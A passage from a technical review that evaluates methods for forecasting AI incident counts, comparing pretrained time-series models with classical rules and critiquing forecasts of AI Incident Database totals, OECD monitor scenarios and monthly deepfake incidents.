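Whether this caution is a flaw depends on what the series does next. Exponential growth always continued in these tests, so any forecast of slower growth was too low. Caution helped on 36 real series, where Chronos-Bolt had the lowest average MASE, 1.19, compared with 1.34 for Theta, 1.66 for exponential smoothing and 2.16 for the drift forecast. It clearly beat exponential smoothing on series with weak trends, but the difference was not statistically significant on series with strong trends. If Chronos-Bolt forecast 36% of the true rise on the invented series, it would predict about 83 after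 four years instead of 160. Halving the growth rate would give a similar forecast of 80.

### TimesFM-3 against classical methods

Ebrahim and El-Kotory generated 7,200 series from nine known processes, including random fluctuation around an average, seasonal patterns, a sudden jump in level, growth that levels off, and counts with many zeros. The histories had 24, 48, 96 or 200 values, and every method forecast the next 12. They compared TimesFM-3 with AutoARIMA, automatic exponential smoothing, Theta, an equal-weight combination of these three, and the last-value forecast, which for seasonal data used the value from the same month of the previous year.

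They fixed the processes, methods, error measures and five hypotheses in a written protocol before making any forecasts. This limits the freedom to choose favourable tests afterwards, though they kept the protocol in their own archive rather than an outside registry. None of the five hypotheses was confirmed without qualification. For example, they expected classical models to have their largest advantage on the shortest series when the data matched the models' assumptions. But TimesFM-3 did relatively well on those series, because the classical software had too little data to choose and fit the right model.

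TimesFM-3 had the lowest average error in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and series length, and AutoARIMA had it in 10. TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method, while AutoARIMA's reached 2.22 times. Ebrahim and El-Kotory chose this worst-case measure after setting the protocol. Four other pretrained models, including Chronos-2, had worst cases between 2.18 and 3.06, so TimesFM-3's consistency does not extend to pretrained models in general.

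The largest losses came on strongly seasonal data. With at least four yearly cycles of history, AutoARIMA's error was 21% to 24% lower on one of the two seasonal processes. The results on short, non-seasonal series matter more for AI counts. The table shows the MASE for three of the processes:

| Process | Past values | Last value | Theta | AutoARIMA | Combination | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
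| Noisy series with a slight upward drift | 24 | 4.41 | 4.48 | 5.28 | 4.66 | 4.66 |
| Same | 48 | 4.25 | 4.18 | 4.68 | 4.31 | 4.27 |
| Jump to a new level | 24 | 0.80 | 1.33 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Same | 48 | 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Growth that levels off | 24 | 5.42 | 3.18 | 1.08 | 1.68 | 1.14 |
| Same | 48 | 4.24 | 2.26 | 1.08 | 0.97 | 0.75 |

With 24 noisy values and a slight drift, the last-value forecast was the most accurate. When growth levelled off, it was by far the worst. TimesFM-3 was then close to the best method at 24 values and clearly ahead at 48. None of the nine processes kept growing exponentially, so the study doesn't show whether TimesFM-3 shares Chronos-2's weakness. The process that levelled off also favours cautious forecasts, because its growth was slowing throughout the forecast period.

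TimesFM-3 was less reliable at longer horizons. In a 48-step test, the growth process had already levelled off near 200, but the model forecast a fall to 128. Its MASE was 8.37, compared with 1.11 for the last-value forecast.

Ebrahim and El-Kotory also cut 1,000 real monthly M4 series to their last 24 values. TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 1.05, against 1.10 for the combination. With 48 values, both had a MASE of about 0.96. They didn't test whether the difference at 24 values was significant, and the models' training data may have included some of these series.

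### Prediction intervals

*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pretrained models give accurate uncertainty estimates. It compared five of them with ARIMA and the neural network N-BEATS on six datasets. For each of nine predicted percentiles, it measured the gap between the share of outcomes that should fall below it and the share that did. If 25% of outcomes fall below the predicted 10th percentile, the gap is 15 points. On five of the six datasets, the pretrained models' average gap was around 5 points or less, generally smaller than that of the two baselines.

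The sixth dataset, monthly patent data, is probably the closest to AI counts. All seven methods had large gaps on it, and their intervals were too narrow. Intervals were also too narrow when models made long forecasts by feeding their own predictions back in as data. Adler and colleagues left the effect of nonstationarity, the main difficulty with AI series, to future work.

Interval coverage in later results also varies with the data. In the simulation, TimesFM-3's 80% intervals contained 80% to 83% of outcomes at each series length, but coverage ranged from 58% to 92% across individual combinations of process and length. On real M4 series, coverage was about 76%. Cherifa found coverage of 77% for Chronos-Bolt and 58% for an older Chronos model. TimesFM-3 also doesn't produce percentiles below the 10th or above the 90th, so planners can't directly get a 90% interval like the one FIRST publishes.

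### Yearly and monthly AI counts

There is very little evidence on series with 10 to 20 yearly values. The closest test, *Forecasting Commencing Enrolments Under Data Sparsity* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2026), uses two series of new enrolments at one university, each with 19 yearly values from 2007 to 2025. Pretrained models given outside information were competitive with classical methods and sometimes more accurate, depending on the series and the information. Part of that information was a yearly score of pressure on the university, which language models assigned after the fact from documents. The researchers restricted the evidence for each score to that year, but the training data of a model from 2026 already covers events in 2020, so the backtest may overstate accuracy.

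TimesFM-3 is a sensible method to include in a backtest on moderately growing series of 24 to 60 monthly counts. Its licence forbids commercial use, so a company's moderation team would need a different model or a separate agreement.

On simulated sparse count series, with about 70% zeros, TimesFM-3 beat the general-purpose classical methods on MASE, but always forecasting zero did even better. TimesFM-3's median forecast was close to zero, which is useless for planning staffing. The average of its nine percentile forecasts was about as accurate as the historical average, a much simpler forecast. The self-driving incident counts would have the same problem because many months have no incidents.

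Adding related data, such as AI usage, may improve a pretrained model's forecasts only slightly. Ghoroghchian and colleagues used Chronos-2 to forecast river flow and gave it readings from an upstream gauge, where changes appear about 14 hours earlier. Its error fell by only 6%. The same readings cut the error of a simple 840-parameter model trained on that river by 24%, which brought it level with Chronos-2.

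A pretrained model will probably forecast too low for a fast-growing count if the growth continues. Giving it the logarithms of the counts may help, since exponential growth then becomes a straight line. But Chronos-Bolt captured only 80% of the slope of straight lines. With the same shortfall, the forecast for the invented series would be about 121 after four years, compared with 160 from constant growth. A backtest should therefore compare a pretrained model with both the constant-growth forecast and a damped one.

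## Yearly totals in the AI Incident Database

Yearly incident totals are short, fast-growing series, and researchers have hardly tested pretrained models on such data. The best-known of these series comes from the AI Incident Database. In November 2025, a team at an AI forecasting hackathon published forecasts of the database's yearly totals up to 2030 and a backtest against a simple baseline. The project won first place among more than 35 entries. Its 2025 forecast can now be compared with a published total, and its 2026 forecast with a partial one.

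### What the database counts

The AI Incident Database grew out of a 2018 spreadsheet. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a set of slides for a NIST workshop, McGregor (2026) explains why its founders chose the word "incident". "Accident" leaves out intended harm, "vulnerability" doesn't describe an event, and "catastrophe" is too specific. An incident is a documented case in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The scope is intentionally broad, and the database lists a fatal self-driving crash, a stock market "flash crash" and a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error as examples.

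Anyone can submit a report. Human editors check whether AI was involved enough to qualify and merge news stories about the same event into one incident. The yearly total is the number of incidents whose recorded date falls in that year, regardless of when the editors added them.

A forecast of the yearly total is a poor guide to the number of people affected, because one incident can be very small or very large. In mid-2026 the editors recorded two delivery robot crashes into Chicago bus shelters, two days apart, as two incidents, and a wave of mistaken bans that hit more than 8,000 Discord users as one. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two incidents in 2024, with one person harmed in each. The twelve they found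 in 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because a few of them summarised warnings or company statistics about many users.

### Why past totals change

Editors keep adding old events to the AI Incident Database. In September 2026 they added a police stalking case from 2022 and a knife attack in Zürich from October 2024. Daniel Atherton, who edits the database, searched Balkan news sources for missed incidents in early 2026, and his *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists many events from 2023 and 2024 that he found. A later search of Kosovo news added about 15 incidents, six of them dated 2025. Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors chose to research, so they don't measure how often harm occurred.

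The website Cybernews counted 346 incidents for 2025, according to TechRound. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of AI data published in April, gives 362. Of the 148 incidents that the editors added from May to July 2026, 41 are dated 2025. The total for 2025 had therefore reached at least 403 by the end of July, unless the editors had removed or redated other incidents.

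The total for 2024 varies for a different reason. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) put it at 233, up 56.4% from the year before, which implies 149 for 2023. The hackathon team also had 149 for 2023 but only 215 for 2024. Late additions can't explain the smaller number, because the team downloaded its data later. The team merged the incidents with a set of risk labels developed at MIT, so incidents without a label probably dropped out.

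Forecasters who use these totals have to say which snapshot they come from, because the growth from 2023 to 2024 is 44% in one and 56% in the other. This difference affects every forecast based on that growth.

### Poisson regression with a bend at 2021

The hackathon team forecast the totals with Poisson regression, a standard method for counts. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when events occur independently of one another at an average rate λ:

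P(y) = λ^y × e^(−λ) / y!

Poisson regression lets λ change over time. In its simplest form, the logarithm of λ follows a straight line:

log λ = a + b × year

The expected count then changes by the same factor, e^b, each year, as in the constant-growth forecast. Poisson regression estimates that factor from every year's count instead of two, so chance variation in a single count matters somewhat less. On the invented series of 10, 14, 20, 27 and 40, it forecasts 55.7 for the next year, compared with 56.6 for the constant-growth forecast.

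The team added several features to this basic model:

- **A bend, or hinge, at 2021.** The model includes an extra term, c × max(0, year − 2021), which is zero up to 2021 and then grows by c each year. With b = 0.2 and c = 0.17, for example, the expected count would grow by 22% a year before the bend and by 45% a year after it. Spline terms also allowed the line to curve slightly.
- **Recency weights.** Recent years count for more when the software fits the model, and the weights fall exponentially with age.
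- **A penalty on large coefficients.** This guards against overfitting by pulling the estimated growth towards zero.
- **A rule against declines.** After fitting, a procedure called isotonic regression replaces any falling stretch of the forecast with a level one. Raw forecasts of 200, 190 and 210, for example, would become 195, 195 and 210. The model therefore can't forecast a lasting fall in incidents, whatever the data show.

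A second model split each total among seven risk categories, such as misinformation and malicious use, and gave extra weight to categories that had recently surged.

The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its average, λ, so if the true average is 120, the standard deviation is about 11. The model forecast 120 incidents for 2023, but the actual count was 149, more than two and a half standard deviations higher. A Poisson count would be that far above its average less than one time in a hundred, so either the average was wrong or the counts vary more than the distribution allows. Both are likely. Incidents aren't independent when an editor adds 15 from one country after a single search, and the team noted that one person had compiled half of the reports.

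The team therefore simulated future growth with a negative binomial distribution, whose variance is λ + λ²/k. A smaller k means more variation. With λ = 120 and k = 25, the standard deviation is about 26, and a count of 149 is no longer surprising.

Although the model is complex, its forecast is very close to constant percentage growth. Its median forecasts are 302 incidents for 2025, 438 for 2026, 628 for 2027, 907 for 2028, 1,318 for 2029 and 1,902 for 2030. Each forecast after the first is 43% to 45% higher than the one before. The latest growth in the team's own data, from 149 to 215, was 44%. Continuing that rate from 215 gives 1,941 incidents in 2030, 2% more than the model's forecast.

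### The backtest of 2022 to 2024

The team forecast each year from 2022 to 2024 using data from earlier years. Its baseline multiplied the average of the last three years by the average recent growth. The baseline's 2022 error in the table is derived from its average error.

| Year | Actual | Model | Model's error | Baseline | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | 95 or 101 | about 3 |
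| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 128 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 160 | 55 |
| Average | | | 15.7 | | 26.4 |

The model's MAE is 41% lower than the baseline's, but its whole advantage comes from 2024. The baseline was closer in both 2022 and 2023, with an average error of 12 against the model's 18. The team acknowledged this and argued that performance in a surge matters most. That is a reasonable preference for a planner who fears being unprepared, but the evidence that the model does better in a surge comes from a single year.

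The baseline was also easy to beat during a surge. It multiplies the average of the last three years by one year's growth, and on a series that grows by 50% a year, that average is well below the latest value. The forecast is therefore only about 6% above the latest value, when the next value will be 50% above it. This is little better than the last-value forecast. For 2024 the baseline forecast 160 incidents, 7% above the 149 of 2023.

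Trend rules give a fairer test for a growing series. Here they are based only on the increase from 98 incidents in 2022 to 149 in 2023. The table scores their 2024 forecasts against both snapshots.

| Method | Forecast for 2024 | Error if actual is 215 | Error if actual is 233 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 149 | 66 | 84 |
| The team's baseline | 160 | 55 | 73 |
| Drift | 200 | 15 | 33 |
| Hackathon model | 204 | 11 | 29 |
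| Constant growth | 227 | 12 | 6 |

The constant-growth rule has about the same error as the model on the team's own snapshot and a much smaller error on the AI Index snapshot. The second comparison slightly disadvantages the model, which was trained on the smaller counts, but the model has no clear lead on either snapshot. The rule also needed only two numbers and no software. In 2024, at least, the model beat its baseline because it assumed continuing growth, and any other method that assumed this would also have beaten the baseline.

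Three test years are also too few to distinguish the model's accuracy from that of the other methods with any confidence, because one unusual year can decide the average. The model's forecasts were too low in all three years, which could be bad luck or could mean that the penalty on large coefficients makes them grow too slowly.

The bend at 2021 makes the backtest look better than a real forecast would have, because the team chose the date after seeing the totals up to 2024. A forecaster at the end of 2021 could not have known that growth was about to change. The bend also had little effect on the test forecasts. If the team coded it in the usual way, the extra term is zero in every year up to 2021, so the training data included no years after the bend for the 2022 forecast, one for 2023 and two for 2024.

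The faster growth after 2021 may not reflect a change in AI. The database launched in 2020, so the growth may partly come from editors and submitters recording events as they happened instead of collecting old ones.

For every test year, the team also used the totals as they stood in 2025. Weekly snapshots of the database go back to March 2021 and would allow a stricter backtest.

### Intervals tuned on the test years

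The team built 90% prediction intervals by simulation, varying the model's parameters, drawing growth at random and recording the range of outcomes. The growth-uncertainty factor controlled the intervals' width. With a factor near 0.60, the intervals contained two of the three outcomes and missed 2023. The team then searched for a better value and chose 0.686, which produced intervals that contained all three. It described the result as well calibrated and slightly conservative.

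This result would be much stronger if the team had set the interval's width before looking at the three outcomes, because any interval will contain three known numbers if it is made wide enough. A fair test would tune the width on some years and score it on others, but three years is very little data to split.

Even without the tuning, three successes would be weak evidence that the intervals have 90% coverage. Intervals that truly cover only 60% of outcomes would contain all three about 22% of the time, compared with 73% for intervals that cover 90%. Also, measured coverage over three years can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so it could not have matched 90%.

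The intervals were also very wide, with an average relative width of 1.68. For a count of 200, that would be a range of about 340 incidents, if the width is relative to the count. The interval for 2030 runs from about 1,250 to 2,500, a width of only 0.66 times its median. Uncertainty should grow with the forecast horizon, but by this measure the team was more certain about 2030 than it had been about the following year. One possible cause is that the long-range simulations let growth vary at random from year to year, so that fast and slow years cancel out, but don't let it slow permanently.

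### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The year had nearly ended when the 2025 forecast was made, so the forecast was partly based on incidents already recorded. The team's method scales up the count so far, using the share of the yearly total that past years had reached by the same month. But the simple rules in the table below use only data up to 2024. The halved-growth forecast assumes that growth continues at half its past rate on a logarithmic scale, as some of the successful M4 methods would.

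| Forecast for 2025 | Value | Error if actual is 362 | Error if actual is 403 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value, from 233 | 233 | 129 | 170 |
| Halved growth, from 233 | 291 | 71 | 112 |
| Hackathon model | 302 | 60 | 101 |
| Constant growth, from 215 | 310 | 52 | 93 |
| Constant growth, from 233 | 364 | 2 | 39 |

The model's forecast was 17% below the AI Index total, and constant growth gave a closer forecast from either starting point. The constant-growth forecast of 364 was nearly exact partly by luck, since growth of 56% in one year happened to be followed by 55% in the next. But the yearly totals are also comparable, because the AI Index counted each year after about the same delay, 2024 in its 2025 edition and 2025 in its 2026 edition.

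A fair comparison adjusts for the model's smaller snapshot, which has 215 incidents, 92% of the AI Index's 233. If the model's data had included the same share of the 2025 incidents, the outcome on its scale would have been about 334. The model would then have missed by 32 incidents and constant growth from 215 by 24. Constant growth would still be closer, but the difference is too small to matter.

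The category forecasts did worse. The model forecast 76 incidents of malicious use and 64 of misinformation in 2025, 140 in total. Deepfakes alone accounted for 179 of the 346 incidents in the Cybernews analysis. The categories don't match exactly, since a deepfake can also count as a privacy violation, for example. Still, the model's forecast that malicious use would fall from 83 incidents in 2024 looks badly wrong. Splitting the total into seven categories leaves very few incidents in each for estimating a trend.

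The model forecast 438 incidents for 2026. Constant growth from the AI Index totals gives 562 and drift gives 491, though both start from the total of 362, which the team did not have. Nobody has published a complete total for 2026, but it can be estimated roughly from the incident numbers. The editors added 336 incidents, numbered 1362 to 1697, from February to about 20 September 2026. In the batch from May to July, 91 of 148 (61%) were dated 2026. If that share held throughout, the database contained a little over 200 incidents from 2026 by late September.

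To reach 438, the editors would have to add about 230 more incidents, more than they added for 2026 in the preceding eight months. Some of these will be added in 2027, just as 41 incidents for 2025 were added late. The model's forecast could still be about right, but the constant-growth rule would need roughly 350 more incidents and now looks too high. If so, 2026 will be the first year since 2022 in which the rule clearly overshoots, and the model's lower growth rate will have made its forecast more accurate.

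People who run such a database may care more about how many incidents they will have to process than about when the events occurred. Counting newly assigned incident numbers measures this directly, and later searches don't change the count for a past quarter. Atherton (2025) reports 101 new incidents from August to October 2025. The next three quarters brought 108, 109 and 148, so the last-value forecast would have missed by 7, 1 and 39. The large miss came when the editors' searches produced a large batch, which an editor who planned those searches could have foreseen but a model of past counts could not.

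### From 2025 to 2030

The project's headline forecast was a 6- to 11-fold increase in yearly incidents by 2030. The team described 215 as the total for 2025, but 215 is the 2024 total in its table, and its forecast for 2025 was 302. The interval of 1,250 to 2,500 incidents for 2030 is about 3.5 to 7 times the 362 that the AI Index counted for 2025.

The forecast depends almost entirely on the assumption that growth continues at the same rate. Starting from the 2024 total of 215 and halving the growth rate on a logarithmic scale gives about 650 incidents in 2030, roughly half the lower end of the model's 90% interval. Starting from the other snapshot's total of 233 and continuing the growth in that snapshot gives about 3,400, far above the upper end. The 18-incident difference between the two snapshots therefore changes the constant-growth forecast for 2030 by nearly 1,500. An interval that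 included both the 650 and the 3,400 would still not cover a decline.

The team recognised that growth can't continue forever and that incidents would probably level off once AI use stopped spreading. It also expected the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act to raise the number of recorded incidents at first, through better detection and reporting, and to reduce severe failures later. The model includes none of these effects and can only continue the trend.

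### The OECD's monitor and three scenarios

The other main source of yearly and monthly totals is the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Software collects its entries from news in many languages, and no editor reviews each one, so it is faster and covers more countries than the AI Incident Database. The AI Index reports a six-month average of 326 incidents a month for the monitor, or about 3,900 a year, which is eleven times the AI Incident Database's total for 2025. Stanford HAI still uses the AI Incident Database as its main source because that database's records are more reliable and stable.

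The monitor's counts depend on what the user selects. The AI Index reports a monthly record of 435 incidents in January 2026. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) reports a peak of 844 a month in early 2024 from the same monitor. The higher figure includes hazards, which are events that could have led to harm, while the AI Index selected only incidents. This probably explains much of the difference. The counts also depend on how much journalists write about AI. The OECD notes that incidents have recently received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

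Cebrian and colleagues used these data, from January 2018 to October 2024, to argue that regulators may soon receive more reports than they can handle. The counts rose from about 20 a month in 2018 to more than 500 by late 2023. They applied exponential smoothing, one of the simple and successful methods in the M competitions, and drew three scenarios for 2030:

- more than 2,500 incidents and hazards a month if AI adoption goes unchecked
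- about 1,000 a month with moderate growth, which regulation slows but doesn't stop
- a decline after 2025, possibly to below the current level, under strong oversight

Exponential smoothing uses only past counts, so it can't estimate the effect of regulation. The effect shown in the scenarios comes from the researchers' assumptions. The paper's forecasting section reports no backtest, no comparison with a simple rule and no probabilities for the three scenarios, and almost any count in 2030 would fit one of them. The hackathon project has a weak baseline and only three test years, but it is the better forecast in this respect because its claims are specific enough to be proved wrong.

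The two sets of forecasts also differ on how regulation affects the counts. The hackathon team expected stricter rules to increase reports at first, while in the most favourable scenario of Cebrian and colleagues, stricter rules reduce incidents after 2025. Both could be right about harm, because a new duty to report can raise the count while harm falls. A regulator who plans capacity from that favourable scenario could have too few staff when the rules take effect.

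Cebrian and colleagues also examined jailbreak prompts, which users write to get around a chatbot's safeguards. In a collection of more than 1,400 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023, the count rose until June 2023, when OpenAI updated ChatGPT, and then fell. They projected the earlier rise forward and attributed the gap between the projection and the actual count to the update. That estimate depends on the projection being right, and a few months of rising counts are weak support for it. A forecaster who had continued the trend in May 2023 would have been badly wrong, while the last-value forecast would have limited the error.

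## Monthly deepfake incidents

Deepfakes are fake images, video or voices made with AI. MIT's overview of the AI Incident Database lists making deepfake videos as the most common purpose of the AI systems involved. Abraham and colleagues used monthly counts of deepfake incidents, which give a forecaster twelve data points a year instead of one. They borrowed their methods from epidemiologists, whose case reports also arrive late, miss many cases and rise with public attention.

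The study covers 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The average stayed below one a month until the end of 2022, then rose to 6.7 from January 2023 to January 2025 and to 13.2 from February to September 2025. Abraham and colleagues fitted three methods to this one series and got forecasts of 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the following year.

### A plateau, a trend and a return to the average

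ARIMA gave 8.8 a month. The version they used, ARIMA(1,1,1), predicts the change from one month to the next:

next change = φ × last change + θ × last forecast error

After the first month, the model sets the unknown forecast errors to zero, so each predicted change is φ times the previous one. If φ is 0.5 and the first predicted change is −2, the next changes are −1, −0.5 and −0.25, and the forecast settles 4 below its starting point. The forecast must level off because the model has no drift, a constant added to each change that would let it keep rising.

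The plateau can lie well below the latest counts. Abraham and colleagues don't give the coefficients of the deepfake model, but they give those of a similar ARIMA model of self-driving incidents. That model is equivalent to single exponential smoothing with α = 0.046, so it moves its estimated level only about 5% of the way towards each new count. After a month with 4 incidents, it forecast 0.8 a month. Similar smoothing would explain how the deepfake model could forecast 8.8 incidents a month after eight months that averaged 13.2.

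Prophet, a free forecasting program from Facebook, gave a forecast of 16.4. It fits a line made of straight segments and extends the last segment into the future. A setting controls how easily the line bends, and Abraham and colleagues chose a value that let it follow the surge of late 2023. The drift rule, worked by hand, gives a similar forecast of about 17. The average rose by 6.5 between the two latest periods, whose midpoints are 16.5 months apart, so it rose by about 0.4 a month. The middle of the forecast year comes ten months after the middle of the latest period, so the rule adds 3.9 to the latest average of 13.2.

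The Gaussian process gave 2.6. It assumes that nearby months have similar values and that the similarity fades with distance. At the rate of fading the software chose, the correlation is 0.88 between months a year apart, 0.61 at two years and 0.14 at four. Far from the data, the forecast therefore returns to a fixed average. The average of all 103 months is only 2.9 because they include more than five years with almost no incidents. At a correlation of 0.88, a forecast one year ahead should not have returned that far. A decline in the last few months probably contributed, since a smooth curve continues in its latest direction for a while before it turns back to the average. Abraham and colleagues also consider this method unreliable over long horizons.

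A strict last-value forecast would repeat the count for September 2025. That count was very incomplete, so the table instead uses the steadier average from February to September as the last value, treating the eight months as one period.

| Method | Assumption | Incidents a month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Return to the average | 2.6 | 0 to 6 |
| ARIMA | New plateau | 8.8 | 5 to 12 |
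| Average of the three methods | None of its own | 9.3 | None given |
| Last value | No change | 13.2 | None given |
| Prophet | Continuing trend | 16.4 | 12 to 21 |

The intervals of the Gaussian process and Prophet do not overlap. Only Prophet's interval contains the recent rate of 13.2 a month, so the other two methods gave a very low probability to that rate continuing. The intervals are also too narrow for single months. Even if the true rate were exactly 8.8, most monthly counts would vary by chance between about 3 and 15, a wider range than ARIMA's 5 to 12.

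### What AIC could decide

Abraham and colleagues chose ARIMA(1,1,1) from eight versions with the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2k − 2 × log-likelihood

The log-likelihood measures how probable the model makes the observed data, and k is the number of parameters. A lower AIC is better, and an extra parameter lowers it only if the fit improves enough to offset the penalty for adding it. The best three versions scored 500.65, 502.46 and 502.49. The gap of 1.8 between the first two means that the second has about 40% as much support from the data as the first. Forecasters commonly treat differences below 2 as too small to decide between models. The worst of the eight versions scored 505.71, only about 5 points behind the best.

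The scores also show that none of the eight versions had a drift term. The best version has a log-likelihood of −247.32 and an AIC of 500.65, which implies three parameters. These are φ, θ and the size of the noise. The same calculation rules out drift in the other seven. All eight versions therefore forecast a plateau, and AIC could only help to choose among those forecasts.

Abraham and colleagues do not score ARIMA, Prophet and the Gaussian process on a common measure. Even a common AIC would only show how well each method fit the months up to September 2025. A rolling backtest would have shown which assumption had produced better forecasts in the past, but they do not report one, nor do they compare the methods with a simple rule.

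### Averaging three incompatible assumptions

Averaging forecasts helps when their errors partly cancel. The three deepfake forecasts differ mainly because of their assumptions. One has incidents levelling off, another has them continuing to rise, and the third has them returning to near zero. These can't all happen in the same year. The average of 9.3 lies outside the intervals of both Prophet and the Gaussian process.

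The average of 9.3 is a sensible planning figure if the three futures are equally likely and a forecast that is too low is as harmful as one that is too high. Nothing in the data supports equal probabilities, and a moderation team that would rather have too many staff than too few should plan for more than 9.3. The average also depends heavily on the choice of methods. It would be 12.6 without the Gaussian process and 5.7 without Prophet.

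Abraham and colleagues recommend planning for several scenarios because the forecasts differ so much. This is better than relying on the average. However, one of their tables understates the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts, listing it as 46.7% of the highest when the gap calculated from the forecasts is 84%.

### The forecasts against incidents since October 2025

Atherton's quarterly lists, which run to the end of July 2026, give dates for nearly all new incidents, so we can score the forecasts approximately. Counting the titles that contain the word "deepfake" gives 14 incidents for October 2025, 6 for November and 11 for December, an average of 10.3 a month. But many titles describe an "AI-generated video" or a "cloned voice" instead. Counting all titles about fake images, video or voices made with AI gives 21, 14 and 25, an average of 20 a month, with a few borderline cases.

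The averages for the ten months to July 2026 are lower, at 5.1 and about 14, partly because the editors have not yet added all the incidents from 2026. The table shows how far each forecast was from the four averages.

| Forecast | Oct–Dec, narrow count (10.3) | Oct–Dec, wide count (20) | Oct–July, narrow count (5.1) | Oct–July, wide count (about 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, 2.6 | 7.7 | 17.4 | **2.5** | 11 |
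| ARIMA, 8.8 | 1.5 | 11.2 | 3.7 | 5 |
| Average, 9.3 | **1.0** | 10.7 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Last value, 13.2 | 2.9 | 6.8 | 8.1 | **0.6** |
| Prophet, 16.4 | 6.1 | **3.6** | 11.3 | 2.6 |

Each of the four columns has a different winner. The wide counts are probably the fairer test, because they seem closer to the definition behind the 13.2. Cybernews counted 179 deepfake incidents in 2025, or about 15 a month, which is close to the rate in Abraham and colleagues' data. TechRound describes these incidents as fake audio, video or images. MIT likewise finds that systems for generating video, voices or images account for around half of recent incidents, a far larger share than incidents with "deepfake" in the title.

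On the wide counts, the last-value forecast and Prophet did best, and the Gaussian process did worst. The last-value forecast was nearly exact over ten months, but its lead over Prophet may shrink or disappear as the editors add more incidents from 2026. The results give no reason to prefer the average of the three methods to the last-value forecast.

### Reporting delay and nowcasting

Abraham and colleagues corrected the latest counts before forecasting. They used nowcasting, which estimates the present level from incomplete data. They divided each recent count by the share of incidents usually known after that much time. For example, if 40% of a month's incidents are usually known by now, a count of 6 becomes 15. They estimated the delays from incidents since 2021. They corrected the last four months because 97.7% of those incidents had appeared within four months, and they limited the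 correction to a factor of five.

The correction is probably too small for months that are more than a few weeks old. By the end of October 2025, the editors had added 7 incidents from that month with "deepfake" in the title. The number rose to 11 by the end of January 2026, 13 by the end of April and 14 by the end of July. The database was therefore still missing at least a fifth of these incidents three months after October ended.

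The likely reason is that the study measures the delay from the incident to a news report. Half of the incidents since 2021 had a delay of one day or less, which is plausible for a newspaper but not for an editor who finds the article later. For example, journalists and fact-checkers had already reported the deepfake advertisements that Atherton added after his Balkan search.

The correction also amplifies chance variation. At the maximum factor of five, one more incident in the latest month raises the corrected count by five. The first of the quarterly lists has only eight incidents of any kind from September 2025, about five of which involve fake images, video or voices. The latest corrected counts, which forecasting methods use to estimate the current level and direction, therefore depend on a handful of incidents and an uncertain multiplier.

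The editors added about 40 incidents a month from February to July 2025 (almost 100 in February and March, over 80 in April and May, and over 60 in June and July) and about 35 a month from August 2025 to April 2026. The slower pace may explain some of the difference between the 13.2 and later counts.

### Exposure and media attention

Abraham and colleagues also estimated how far wider use of deepfake tools and more press coverage had raised the counts, using a negative binomial regression. Written without logarithms, the model is:

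expected incidents = exposure × e^(a + b × time + c × time² + d × media attention)

Exposure means the opportunity for harm to occur. Miles driven measure it well for cars, but nobody knows how many people make deepfakes. As a substitute, Abraham and colleagues used the stars that users of GitHub, a software-sharing site, had given to eight deepfake and voice-cloning projects. A star's weight halves every 24 months, so 1,000 stars from two years ago count as 500.

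Media attention here means Google search interest in "deepfake", on a scale from 0 to 100. A month with search interest 24 points higher had about 88% more expected incidents, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect (p = 0.12).

They then compared the actual counts with the expected ones. The months from February to September 2025 had the highest raw counts in the whole series, but after the adjustment they were close to the historical average, because the exposure measure had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues say they can't tell whether deepfakes had become less harmful per use or the measure had grown faster than actual use. The eight projects' GitHub stars also don't reflect the use of commercial services such as Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that Grok produced an estimated 6,700 sexualised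 images an hour around the start of 2026.

The forecasts corrected only for reporting delay, because planners need to know how many incidents to expect. A change in press coverage can therefore make any of the three forecasts wrong even if the number of deepfakes stays the same.

### Self-driving cars as a check

There is no independent record for checking how well the database tracks actual harm from deepfakes, but there is one for self-driving cars. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and to report the miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database over 85 months.

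The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to 0.20 at most, which was not statistically significant.

They also used the same rules to assign each month in each series to one of their six phases. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance was achieved:

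(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The two records can move in opposite directions after the same event. The robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the California reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AI Incident Database, the average for the following six months rose because the suspension brought more news coverage.

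This check isn't conclusive for deepfakes. The California reports include minor collisions that no journalist would cover, while the database also contains incidents from outside California. The self-driving series also has only about a quarter as many incidents as the deepfake series, and a larger series might track harm better. Still, the check is the study's only direct evidence of how well the database tracks harm, and the result was poor even for car accidents, which are much easier to notice than private deepfakes.

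### Forecasts of reports

The three methods forecast how many deepfake incidents one database will record. Their forecasts would also describe the growth of harm if the database recorded a constant share of harmful deepfakes. Mengesha and colleagues use this argument to defend using trends rather than absolute numbers, since a stable bias affects every period equally.

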